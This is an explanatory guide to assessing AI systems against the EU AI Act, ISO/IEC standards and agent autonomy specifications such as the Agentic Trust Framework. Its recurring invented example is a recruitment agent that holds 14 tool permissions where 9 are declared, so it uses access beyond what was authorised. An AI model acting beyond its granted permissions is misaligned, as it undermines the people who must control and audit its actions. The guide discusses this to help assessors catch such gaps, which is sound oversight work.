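# How AI systems are assessed for conformance with governance and autonomy standards

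## What conformance assessment is and which AI standards it serves

A conformance assessment is a check of whether something meets the requirements of a standard. The result states which requirements it meets fully, partly or not at all. Engineers inspected steam boilers this way in the nineteenth century, and most electrical goods, toys and medical devices on sale today have gone through some version of the process. AI systems are a recent addition, largely because of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires the provider of certain systems (the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) to complete an assessment before putting the system on the market.

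The vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which defines conformance assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN/CLC/TR 17894, 2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, applies these definitions to AI and notes that the demonstration can have a negative result. ISO and EU law both use the term "conformity". Here "conformance assessment" is the general term, and "conformity assessment" refers only to the EU's legal procedure or appears in official titles.

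Requirements have to be stated because nobody can assess whether a recruitment system is fair, for example, until somebody has written down what counts as fair and how to measure it. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of guidance for people who design assessments of AI systems, lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, truthfulness and verifiability. Some commentators objected that evaluating a system for all of them would take too long. The drafters answered that a scheme would pick only a few, and that any property that nobody could describe measurably would probably be dropped from the list, "because conformity assessment will not be possible".

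### The four steps

ISO/IEC 17000 divides every assessment into four steps: selection, determination, review and attestation, and surveillance. Assessing an electric kettle is a simple example of how they work.

In selection, the assessor decides which standard applies to the kettle, which of the standard's requirements matter for this model, how many kettles to examine, and how to examine them. These choices limit everything that comes later. Ten kettles that the manufacturer hand-picked are weaker evidence than ten taken at random from the warehouse, however carefully the laboratory tests them.

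During determination, the assessor gathers facts about the kettle but does not yet decide whether it conforms. The assessor boils it dry to see whether the cut-out trips, measures the temperature of the handle, reads the wiring diagram and perhaps visits the factory.

In the review, someone who preferably did not run the tests checks whether the results cover every selected requirement and are sound enough to rely on. Someone then decides whether the kettle meets the requirements. Passing one requirement does not make up for failing another, so a kettle with a cool handle does not pass if the cut-out failed on one kettle in ten. If the kettle does meet the requirements, the next step is attestation, which means issuing a statement of conformance based on that decision.

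Surveillance is an optional step that checks whether the statement is still true. The factory may change its thermostat supplier, so a year later the assessor buys a few kettles in ordinary shops and repeats some of the tests. This step is more demanding for AI, because a kettle stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a provider can replace an AI system's underlying model or widen its access to other software overnight. The old statement then describes a system that is no longer in use.

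### Who assesses, and what they do

If the kettle's manufacturer carries out all of this and signs the result, the assessment is first-party and the statement is usually a declaration. A supermarket chain that tests kettles before stocking them is doing a second-party assessment, because it has an interest in the product as a buyer. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both the manufacturer and the buyer. For AI, the 2024 ISO/IEC draft extends the second party to anyone who will use the system or be affected by its use, so even a job applicant could in principle count as one. The AI Act lets many providers of high-risk systems use first-party assessment.

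These steps include several activities that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. A separate international standard governs the bodies that carry out each activity, and CEN-CENELEC map AI assessment onto the same standards.

| Activity | What happens | Standard for the body doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A laboratory measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure, for example an error rate on a set of applications | ISO/IEC 17025 |
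| Inspection | An expert examines the object and judges it against the requirements, partly on professional judgement | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Verification and validation | A body confirms that a claim is true, or that it is plausible for an intended use | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Audit and certification of a management system | Auditors interview staff and sample records to see how an organisation runs its processes; the body then decides on a certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
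| Certification of a product, process or service | An independent body reviews the evidence about the object and decides on a certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory, inspection body or certifier is competent | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Testing, inspection and audit belong to determination because they are ways of finding things out. Certification is attestation by a third party. Accreditation is a check on the assessors themselves. In EU law, it is the last level of public control and is carried out by a national body. The phrase "accredited AI system" therefore misuses the term. Accreditation shows a buyer that the certifier is fit to do a given kind of work, but the accreditation body may never have looked at the system named on the certificate.

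### Why the object of the assessment matters

Under ISO/IEC 17000, almost anything can be the object of an assessment, including a product, a process, a set of data, a design, a claim, a person or an organisation. For AI, the choice between assessing the system and assessing the organisation behind it causes the most misunderstanding.

An invented example, used throughout the later sections, illustrates the difference. A company uses an AI agent to help with recruitment. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited supervision. This one ranks 1,200 job applications a month, books interviews itself and proposes 900 rejections, which two recruiters must approve. Its documentation lists 9 tool permissions (rights to use other software, such as a calendar or an applicant database), but the agent holds 14.

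Suppose the company in this example has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, so the auditors will have asked whether the company has an AI policy, makes somebody responsible for granting permissions, assesses its risks and corrects its mistakes. They will have checked only a sample, which may not have included the recruitment agent. The certificate can therefore be sound even though the agent holds five permissions that nobody declared. But a declaration that the agent itself meets a standard with a rule on permissions is wrong as long as the number of permissions it holds differs from the number declared.

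Standards writers disagree about how much weight a management system certificate should carry. The 2024 ISO/IEC draft suggested "joint certification", in which a certifier examines the AI system as a product and relies heavily on the ISO/IEC 42001 controls of the organisation behind it. Supporters called the combination the strongest basis for trust. Others said that it was not new, because many product schemes already examine the manufacturer's management system, and that the extra label would only confuse the market. A third group opposed relying on management systems because the organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and both may fall short of what outsiders would accept. Another complaint was that the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given what the EU was asking for.

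The third objection is hard to answer when a company has only the management certificate, but it is weaker when the agent has been assessed too. In the invented case, the certificate gives some reason to expect that the company will notice the five extra permissions and remove them, and an assessment of the agent shows whether it has.

### Three families of standards

#### The EU AI Act and its harmonised standards

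The AI Act is binding law. For systems that it classes as high-risk, among them many used in hiring, it lays down requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logging and human oversight, mostly in general terms. The detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas:

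- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management for providers, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment itself

Harmonised standards are voluntary. The incentive to follow them is the presumption of conformity, which means that a system that complies with a cited standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Commission's public guidance describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. In a February 2026 letter about the standards, the Commission went further and wrote that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". The first description is safer to rely on, because an authority can rebut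 a presumption. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that maps the Act's requirements to its clauses, and an assessor should read that annex before crediting a provider with conformity.

A standard gains this effect only when the Commission cites it; publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. The Commission first requests the standard, and JTC 21, a joint technical committee of the two bodies, then writes it. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft or vote, and interested parties can comment on the draft during a public enquiry. The Commission reviews the finished text against a checklist and decides whether to cite it. A member state or the European Parliament can later object to a cited standard, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

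The checklist fairly describes what makes any requirement assessable. The European Commission looks for wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. It also wants requirements to cover the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A standard on quality management fits that last criterion poorly, because it is about how a company organises itself. But Article 17 of the Act regulates exactly that, and the Commission has evidently not treated the criterion as a bar.

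#### The ISO/IEC 42000 series

The ISO/IEC standards apply worldwide and are voluntary, although a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements that an organisation can be certified against. The related ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. ISO/IEC 42006 is for the bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42007, which is unfinished, is for those who design assessment schemes.

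A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission examined whether the standard could serve for Article 17 of the Act and judged it unsuitable, citing fundamental differences in how the two texts define risk and in the purposes of their management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation considers in relation to its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its reputation and budget well and still neglect the risk of harm to people whose applications it rejects. The certificate may still be useful evidence that certain processes exist, but it does not prove compliance with the Act.

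#### Specifications for AI agents

The newest group of standards covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions. These standards typically grade how much an agent may do without prior human approval and tie controls to the grade, such as a narrow list of permitted tools, a record of each action, or a human decision before any step that is hard to reverse. They are voluntary unless a contract or purchasing rule makes them binding, and following one does not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

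Agent specifications fill a gap that the other two families leave. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's autonomy, among other factors, but the Act contains no scale of autonomy, and none of the ten areas in the Commission's request is specific to agents. ISO/IEC 42001 would lead a company to ask who may grant an agent its permissions, but it doesn't specify how many permissions a recruitment agent should have. The invented agent can fall under all three families. The Act applies because of the agent's purpose, ISO/IEC 42001 applies if the company chooses to adopt it, and an agent specification applies if the company or one of its customers wants the permissions and approvals checked in detail.

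### Where the standards stood in December 2026

The European standards are late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, their technical boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The difficulties were partly with the content of the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

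The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not yet available.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286, four days after the date of that regulation. It covers quality management systems for the purposes of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. In the three months between its adoption and that date, a provider that followed every clause of EN 18286 would not have gained any presumption of conformity.

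EN 18286 covers how organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, set up, run and maintain their quality management. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, aimed especially at Article 17. In the terms used above, its object is the organisation. If the provider of the invented recruitment agent follows EN 18286 fully, it is presumed to conform on quality management. The provider must still show by other means whether the two recruiters really exercise oversight over the 900 proposed rejections.

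The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) reports that the remaining standards were still in development as of its last update on 21 October 2026. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many other systems are built. It pointed developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

The most important unfinished text for assessment is the draft prEN 18285. It will set out procedures for assessing AI systems against all the requirements of the Act, both where the provider assesses itself under Annex VI and where a notified body takes part under Annex VII. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. Providers of systems that are not high-risk may use the standard voluntarily. On its *AI Conformity assessment framework* page,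 DIN, the German standards body, still lists the draft as a project begun in October 2024 and gives no publication date. Until the standard is published, assessors have to work from the annexes of the Act.

The technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894 is some help in the meantime because it reviews existing practice and its gaps. It names ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. But it contains no requirements to assess against, and it uses the February 2024 text of the Act, in which some annexes are numbered differently than in the final law. Anyone using the report has to check each reference against the amended Act.

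ISO/IEC 42007 is not finished either. The latest version, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), is a 24-page draft from August 2026. ISO/IEC list it as in the enquiry phase, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The 2024 draft contained only guidance, with no binding "shall" requirements. If the final text does the same, nobody will be able to claim conformance with ISO/IEC 42007 as organisations can with ISO/IEC 42001. Its use will be to make schemes more alike, for instance in how they choose the object of assessment, describe its properties and handle software updates.

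### The dispute over how the European standards are written

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their working papers are not public. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, ensure that minutes and working documents became public, and improve the balance of interests in a process that it said a few large companies dominated. The group could cite rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which had held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and, in March 2024, found an overriding public interest in access to them.

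The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the 2024 judgment therefore does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On balance within the committee, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login. The platform also shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

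The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter to the Commission's president dated 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on papers from the drafting process, which leaves open whether there is a public interest in releasing those too.

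The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), issued on 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and that finished standards receive a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions. The press notice two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC appear to have replied publicly by early December.

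When a statute is ambiguous, a lawyer can turn to the parliamentary debates to see what the legislators meant. An assessor outside the committee has no comparable record for an unclear clause of EN 18286, so two careful assessors may interpret it differently. The legal framework could change. In October, Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012.

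## Setting the scope by system, risk level and autonomy

The selection step ends with a scope statement, in which the assessor and the organisation agree what the assessment will cover before anyone collects evidence. If the statement omits a tool, nobody will examine it, and the system may pass even if that tool is its most dangerous part.

### What the scope statement fixes

The statement names the system and its version. A release number is enough for most software, but an AI agent can change in several places, so the entry should also identify the underlying model, the prompts (the standing instructions the agent works from) and the connected tools, each by version or date. It shouldn't say "latest version", because a year later nobody can tell which version that was. The standard needs a version number too. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), a self-assessment of a software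 toolkit, assesses toolkit version 3.1.0 against version 0.9.0 of the standard and gives both numbers at the top.

The boundary determines which components count as the system. For an agent, these are the model, the prompts, the tools and the permissions to use them, any memory it keeps between tasks, and the people who approve or correct its actions. The people belong inside the boundary because an assessor cannot check human oversight without them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, sets the boundary around the whole "agent solution". If several agents work together, or one directs the others, the organisation authorises them as a single system, including the tools they share and the logic that coordinates them.

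EU law defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. An assessor therefore has to read the sales material as well as the instructions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote them. The purpose also affects who counts as the provider. A company that buys a general-purpose assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants has changed its intended purpose, and under Article 25 of the AI Act it can take on the provider's obligations. The statement should name both the provider and the deployer (the party that uses the system).

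The entry for place of use covers more than the country. The World Economic Forum defines "operational context" as the workflow, users, connected systems, classes of data and jurisdictions in which an agent acts, and this list is a good checklist for the entry.

Finally, the statement lists what it leaves out and why. For example, "Calendar tool: not covered, because the agent's account has no access to it" gives a reason that a reader can check.

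### The EU classification as a decision procedure

Under the AI Act, a system's class determines which requirements apply and who assesses it. The Commission's draft guidelines give the most detailed account of how to classify a system, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

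The first step is to determine whether the software is an AI system. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which excludes a lot of automated decision-making software.

If it is an AI system, the assessor checks it against the prohibited uses in Article 5. A match ends the procedure, because no assessment can make the system lawful. The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, is especially relevant to employers. The European Union added two further bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. For these two bans, the assessor has to look at what the system can produce as well as its stated purpose,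 because they can apply to a provider that never intended such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards against it are inadequate.

#### The product route

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system is high-risk under this provision if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if that law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

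The 2026 amendments narrowed both conditions. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety functions is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs third-party assessment only for reasons such as radio interference no longer meets the second condition. The European Union also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation.

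#### The listed uses

Article 6(2) of the EU AI Act makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, among them biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and within each area only the listed uses count. Point 4(a) lists recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads "evaluate" broadly, to include systems that appreciably influence who is hired even if they don't make the decision, for example by putting some applicants higher on a list.

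A high-risk system stays in that class even if a person makes the final decision. Many organisations assume otherwise, but the Commission explicitly rejects this view. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it to argue that those requirements do not apply.

#### The exception and its limit

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does at least one of the following:

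- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The Commission's recruitment examples show how narrow the exception is.

| System | Draft classification | Reason |
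|---|---|---|
| Schedules interviews from calendars and candidates' preferences | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Checks a bar membership number against the official register | Exempt | Confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from skills that a recruiter has listed | Exempt | The recruiter has set the criteria |
| Decides which skills the job requires and writes the description | High-risk | The system sets the criteria |
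| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |
| Produces risk scores from background checks | High-risk | Performs profiling |

In its draft, the European Commission writes that there is no separate test of risk beyond the four conditions, but also that providers must interpret those conditions in light of the rule that the system should not materially influence the decision. A provider relying on the exception would be wise to have evidence on both the conditions and the system's influence on the decision.

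The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. A tool that ranks applicants on their likely suitability does this. A tool that audits past hiring decisions also does this if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

The provider decides whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The document should describe the intended purpose, the listed use, the condition relied on and why there is no profiling. An assessor should ask for this document whenever a provider describes a recruitment tool as exempt. Market surveillance authorities can also ask for it, and can impose penalties if they find that the provider misclassified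 the system to avoid the rules.

### From class to procedure and deadline

| Class | Procedure | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | None; the practice is unlawful | 2 February 2025; the two newest bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Annex III, biometrics | Notified body (Annex VII), or internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, all other uses | Internal control by the provider (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
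| Annex I, Section A products | The procedure in the product's own legislation, with the Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B products | The product's own legislation, which is to absorb equivalent requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Exempt under Article 6(3) | No conformity assessment; documentation and registration | 2 December 2027 |

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body.

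For products in Section A, the assessor follows the sector's procedure and adds the Act's requirements, including an assessment of the quality management system. If a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the sector's procedure takes precedence. Some product laws allow a manufacturer to assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Union kept that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules adopted by the Commission) covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286, on quality management, does not meet this condition. Manufacturers cannot use the option in practice until the other standards are available or the Commission adopts common specifications.

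The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. A provider that assesses a recruitment system in December 2026 is preparing for a duty that begins a year later. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was placed there by the relevant date, so the scope statement should record when that happened. Agents change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

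### Autonomy levels in the Agentic Trust Framework

Specifications for AI agents start from how freely a system may act, which plays no part in this classification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) presents an open specification that applies "zero trust", the security principle that no user or system should be trusted by default, to AI agents. The specification has 25 requirements, grouped into five elements.

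| Element | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Identity | Unique identifier; credentials bound to it; named owner; declared purpose; machine-readable list of capabilities |
| Behaviour | Structured logs; every action attributed to an agent; baseline of normal behaviour; anomaly detection; retrievable reasons for decisions |
| Data governance | Validated input; protection against injected instructions; protection of personal and health data; validated output; data lineage (a record of where data came from) |
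| Segmentation | List of permitted resources; list of permitted actions; limits on rate; limits on the impact of one action; limits on cumulative damage |
| Incident response | Automatic halt after repeated failures; manual stop in under a second; cancellation of all sessions; reversal of actions where possible; fallback to a lower level of autonomy |

An agent starts at the lowest of four levels and earns its way up. The framework names the levels after jobs.

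| Level | What the agent may do | Human role | Conditions for promotion to this level include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read, analyse and report | Continuous oversight | Starting level |
| Junior | Recommend actions and carry them out once approved | Approves every action | 2 weeks as Intern; vulnerability assessment |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action, then notify people | Learns of actions afterwards | 4 weeks as Junior; accuracy above 95%; penetration test |
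| Principal | Act independently within a domain and escalate unusual cases | Strategic oversight | 8 weeks as Senior; accuracy above 99%; adversarial testing |

More requirements become binding as the level rises. According to *Perspective*, a commercial page about the framework, personal data protection is mandatory at every level. Input validation and protection against injection become mandatory at Junior, output validation at Senior, and data lineage only at Principal.

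The level at which other requirements become binding is less clear. Microsoft treats the reversal of actions and both limits on impact as Principal-level requirements, but the Cloud Security Alliance names limits on individual transactions as one of the things that keep a Senior agent's risk moderate. If Microsoft's reading is right, an agent can begin acting without approval before anyone has to be able to undo its actions, which seems the wrong way round. An assessor should copy the binding level of each requirement from the version of the specification named in the scope, not from a summary.

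#### Promotion and demotion

An agent must pass five gates to be promoted: performance, security validation, business value, incident record and governance sign-off. The business and technical owners approve every promotion. Promotion to Senior also requires approval from the security team, and promotion to Principal requires it from a risk committee. A critical incident at the current level blocks promotion. The minimum periods add up to 14 weeks, so an agent could go from read-only access to near-independence in a little over three months.

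The Cloud Security Alliance gives two different measures for the Senior level's performance gate. In one place the threshold is accuracy above 95%, and in another it is people accepting more than 95% of the agent's recommendations. In the invented example, the agent would pass on acceptance if the two recruiters overruled no more than 44 of its 900 proposed rejections in a month. The easiest way to reach that figure is to approve proposals without reading them. The Alliance lists approval fatigue as a main risk at the Junior level, so an assessor should ask for a check of accuracy that does not depend on the approvers.

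A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent, and the fallback requirement lets an organisation lower an agent's level when problems arise. There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. The Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent spent two weeks as an Intern and four as a Junior. By then, staff approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes, but the agent had not yet acted without approval.

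In *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the Alliance builds further on the framework by combining it with its own governance model for people who own agents. But the Alliance's table matching the framework to the AI Act is not a safe basis for a scope statement, because it pairs incident response with Article 62. In the final Act, Article 62 concerns support for smaller companies, and the duty to report serious incidents is in Article 73.

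### Autonomy, authority and consequence

The four levels combine two things that can vary separately. An Intern, for instance, is by definition an agent with read-only access, however freely it plans its work. The World Economic Forum separates the concepts:

- **Autonomy** is the degree to which an agent decides how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without direction from a person in real time.
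- **Authority** is what the agent has permission to do, such as reading, writing, communicating or making payments. It includes speaking for the organisation and, where explicitly granted, making binding commitments.
- **Consequential events** are outputs with a significant impact, whether legal, financial, ethical or of another kind, inside or outside the organisation.

A market research agent that works for hours and chooses its own methods has high autonomy, but it has little authority if it can only read public websites. A payroll agent that runs each month when an employee tells it to has less autonomy, but its errors are expensive because it has the authority to pay people.

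Separating authority from autonomy helps an assessor notice the invented recruitment agent's five undeclared permissions. These widen the agent's authority but need not change how it plans its work or which actions need approval, so an assessor who recorded only an autonomy level could miss them. However, the Forum's scheme has no numerical thresholds for autonomy and is harder to turn into a pass or fail. Its three concepts are better for describing an agent than for setting the requirements that apply to it, for which the Agentic Trust Framework is better suited.

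### Why a risk class and an autonomy level can diverge

A system's risk class depends on what it is used for, while its autonomy level depends on how freely it can act. A program that scores job applicants and shows the scores to a recruiter may have no more than Intern-level autonomy, but it is high-risk under the AI Act. An agent that reorders office supplies by itself and reports afterwards acts at Senior level, but Annex III does not cover that use.

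Each measure misses some changes that the other detects. Suppose the company in the invented example stopped requiring approval for rejections. The EU class and the procedure would stay the same, because recruitment was already a listed use. The autonomy level for rejections would rise from Junior to Senior, and the controls required under the framework would increase with it. Suppose instead that the company moved an agent from ordering stationery to rejecting applicants, with the same freedom to act. Its autonomy level would stay the same, even though its errors could now prevent people from getting jobs.

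The scope statement should record risk level and autonomy separately, each with its own reasons. If they were merged into a single score, an assessor could not tell whether a high result came from the system's use or from its freedom to act, and these need different remedies. For example, removing a permission from a recruitment agent reduces its autonomy but leaves it in the high-risk class.

### Scoping the invented recruitment agent

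The hypothetical agent's three functions fall under three different levels. Ranking the 1,200 monthly applications is Intern-type work if the agent only reads and reports. Proposing the 900 rejections is Junior-type, because no rejection takes effect until the recruiters approve it. Booking interviews is Senior-type, because the agent does it without asking, and the agent should notify someone afterwards.

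The safest choice is to assess the whole agent at Senior, the highest level at which it acts. If the company assessed it at Junior because so much of its output is proposals to reject applicants, output validation would not be mandatory, even though applicants receive interview bookings that nobody has checked. If the company moved booking to a separate agent with its own account and permissions, it could assess the ranking agent at a lower level.

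That split would not change the EU risk class. An interview scheduler would be exempt on its own, but the European Commission treats several components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This expressly includes agents that work through linked actions. A component falls outside this rule only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision. In the invented case, the booking follows from the ranking, so the whole configuration is high-risk.

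| Item | Entry for the invented agent |
|---|---|
| System and version | Recruitment agent, with the versions of its model, prompts and tool connections on the first day of the assessment |
| Boundary | Model, prompts, memory, all 14 tool permissions and the two recruiters |
| Intended purpose | Rank 1,200 applications a month, book interviews and propose rejections for approval |
| Place of use | The company's recruitment in the EU |
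| EU class and procedure | High-risk under Annex III, point 4(a); no exception, because ranking is profiling; internal control under Annex VI |
| Agent standard | Agentic Trust Framework, numbered version, Senior level |
| Exclusions | Compliance with employment and data protection law, because each needs its own legal review |

### Boundaries that miss the risk

The most common shortcut is to assess only the model, often because its supplier has already published test results. Those results may show how the model handles applications from different groups, but they cannot show which databases the agent can change or whether the recruiters read what they approve. The model still belongs in the scope because, as the World Economic Forum points out, many agents in one organisation may run on the same model, so a single weakness can affect all of them at once. The Forum proposes authorising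 and monitoring each deployment separately.

A boundary can also leave out a risky tool by accident. If the assessor copies the invented agent's tool list from its documentation, the scope will contain only 9 permissions. The assessor will then find that every permission in scope is declared in the documentation, but only because the list came from there. A list taken from the live access settings would include the other five.

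Deliberate omissions are harder to spot because they usually come with a plausible reason. A company might leave out the tool that sends rejection letters, on the grounds that it is part of the email system and another team runs it. If the agent can call the tool, it belongs inside the boundary whichever team runs it, and the entry on people should show that the other team is responsible for it.

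## Choosing the assessor and judging independence

Once the scope is fixed, the organisation must choose an assessor. For most AI systems the law doesn't restrict this choice, and anyone may assess an agent against a voluntary specification. But a customer or insurer may not trust the result if the people who built the system also assessed it.

### Five kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Cost | Access | Expertise | Independence |
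|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Staff time | Complete and immediate | Knows the system best, but perhaps not the standard | None, because it reviews its own work |
| Separate internal team | Staff time, including time to learn the system | Good if management supports it | Knows the company; may lack AI specialists | Limited by a shared employer and often a shared manager |
| Paid outside firm | A fee, plus staff time to answer questions | Whatever the contract grants | Varies widely, because anyone can offer the service | Moderate; the company chooses and pays the firm |
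| Accredited certification body | A fee, which recurs if there is surveillance | Whatever the certification scheme requires | An accreditation body has checked it for a named kind of work | Moderate; the client pays, but impartiality rules apply |
| Notified body | A fee and possibly a long wait | The AI Act grants access to documentation and data | A member state has designated it for named kinds of system | Stronger because of public supervision, but the provider usually still chooses and pays it |

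Accreditation is useful evidence of competence only if it covers the work in question. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, points out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditing management systems, does not show that a certifier can assess a technical system. Inspection bodies' accreditation, in turn, does not cover quality management systems. For the notified-body procedure, which covers both technical systems and quality management systems, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard.

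ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. These add to the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which already bars certifiers from offering consultancy on management systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that ISO/IEC 42006 treats independence as impartiality, meaning who controls the certifier and what interests it has. The standard does not address whether the certifier's AI tools share a model with the system under audit, or whether somebody could have altered the records. A company should ask whether a certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42006, but that accreditation does not show that the certifier can test an agent.

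### The shortage of notified bodies

*Notification*, a guidance page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains how an assessment body becomes a notified body. A member state verifies and designates the body, then officially informs the Commission and the other member states. The page also states that every high-risk system needs a notified body, which is too broad, since recruitment systems, for example, use internal control.

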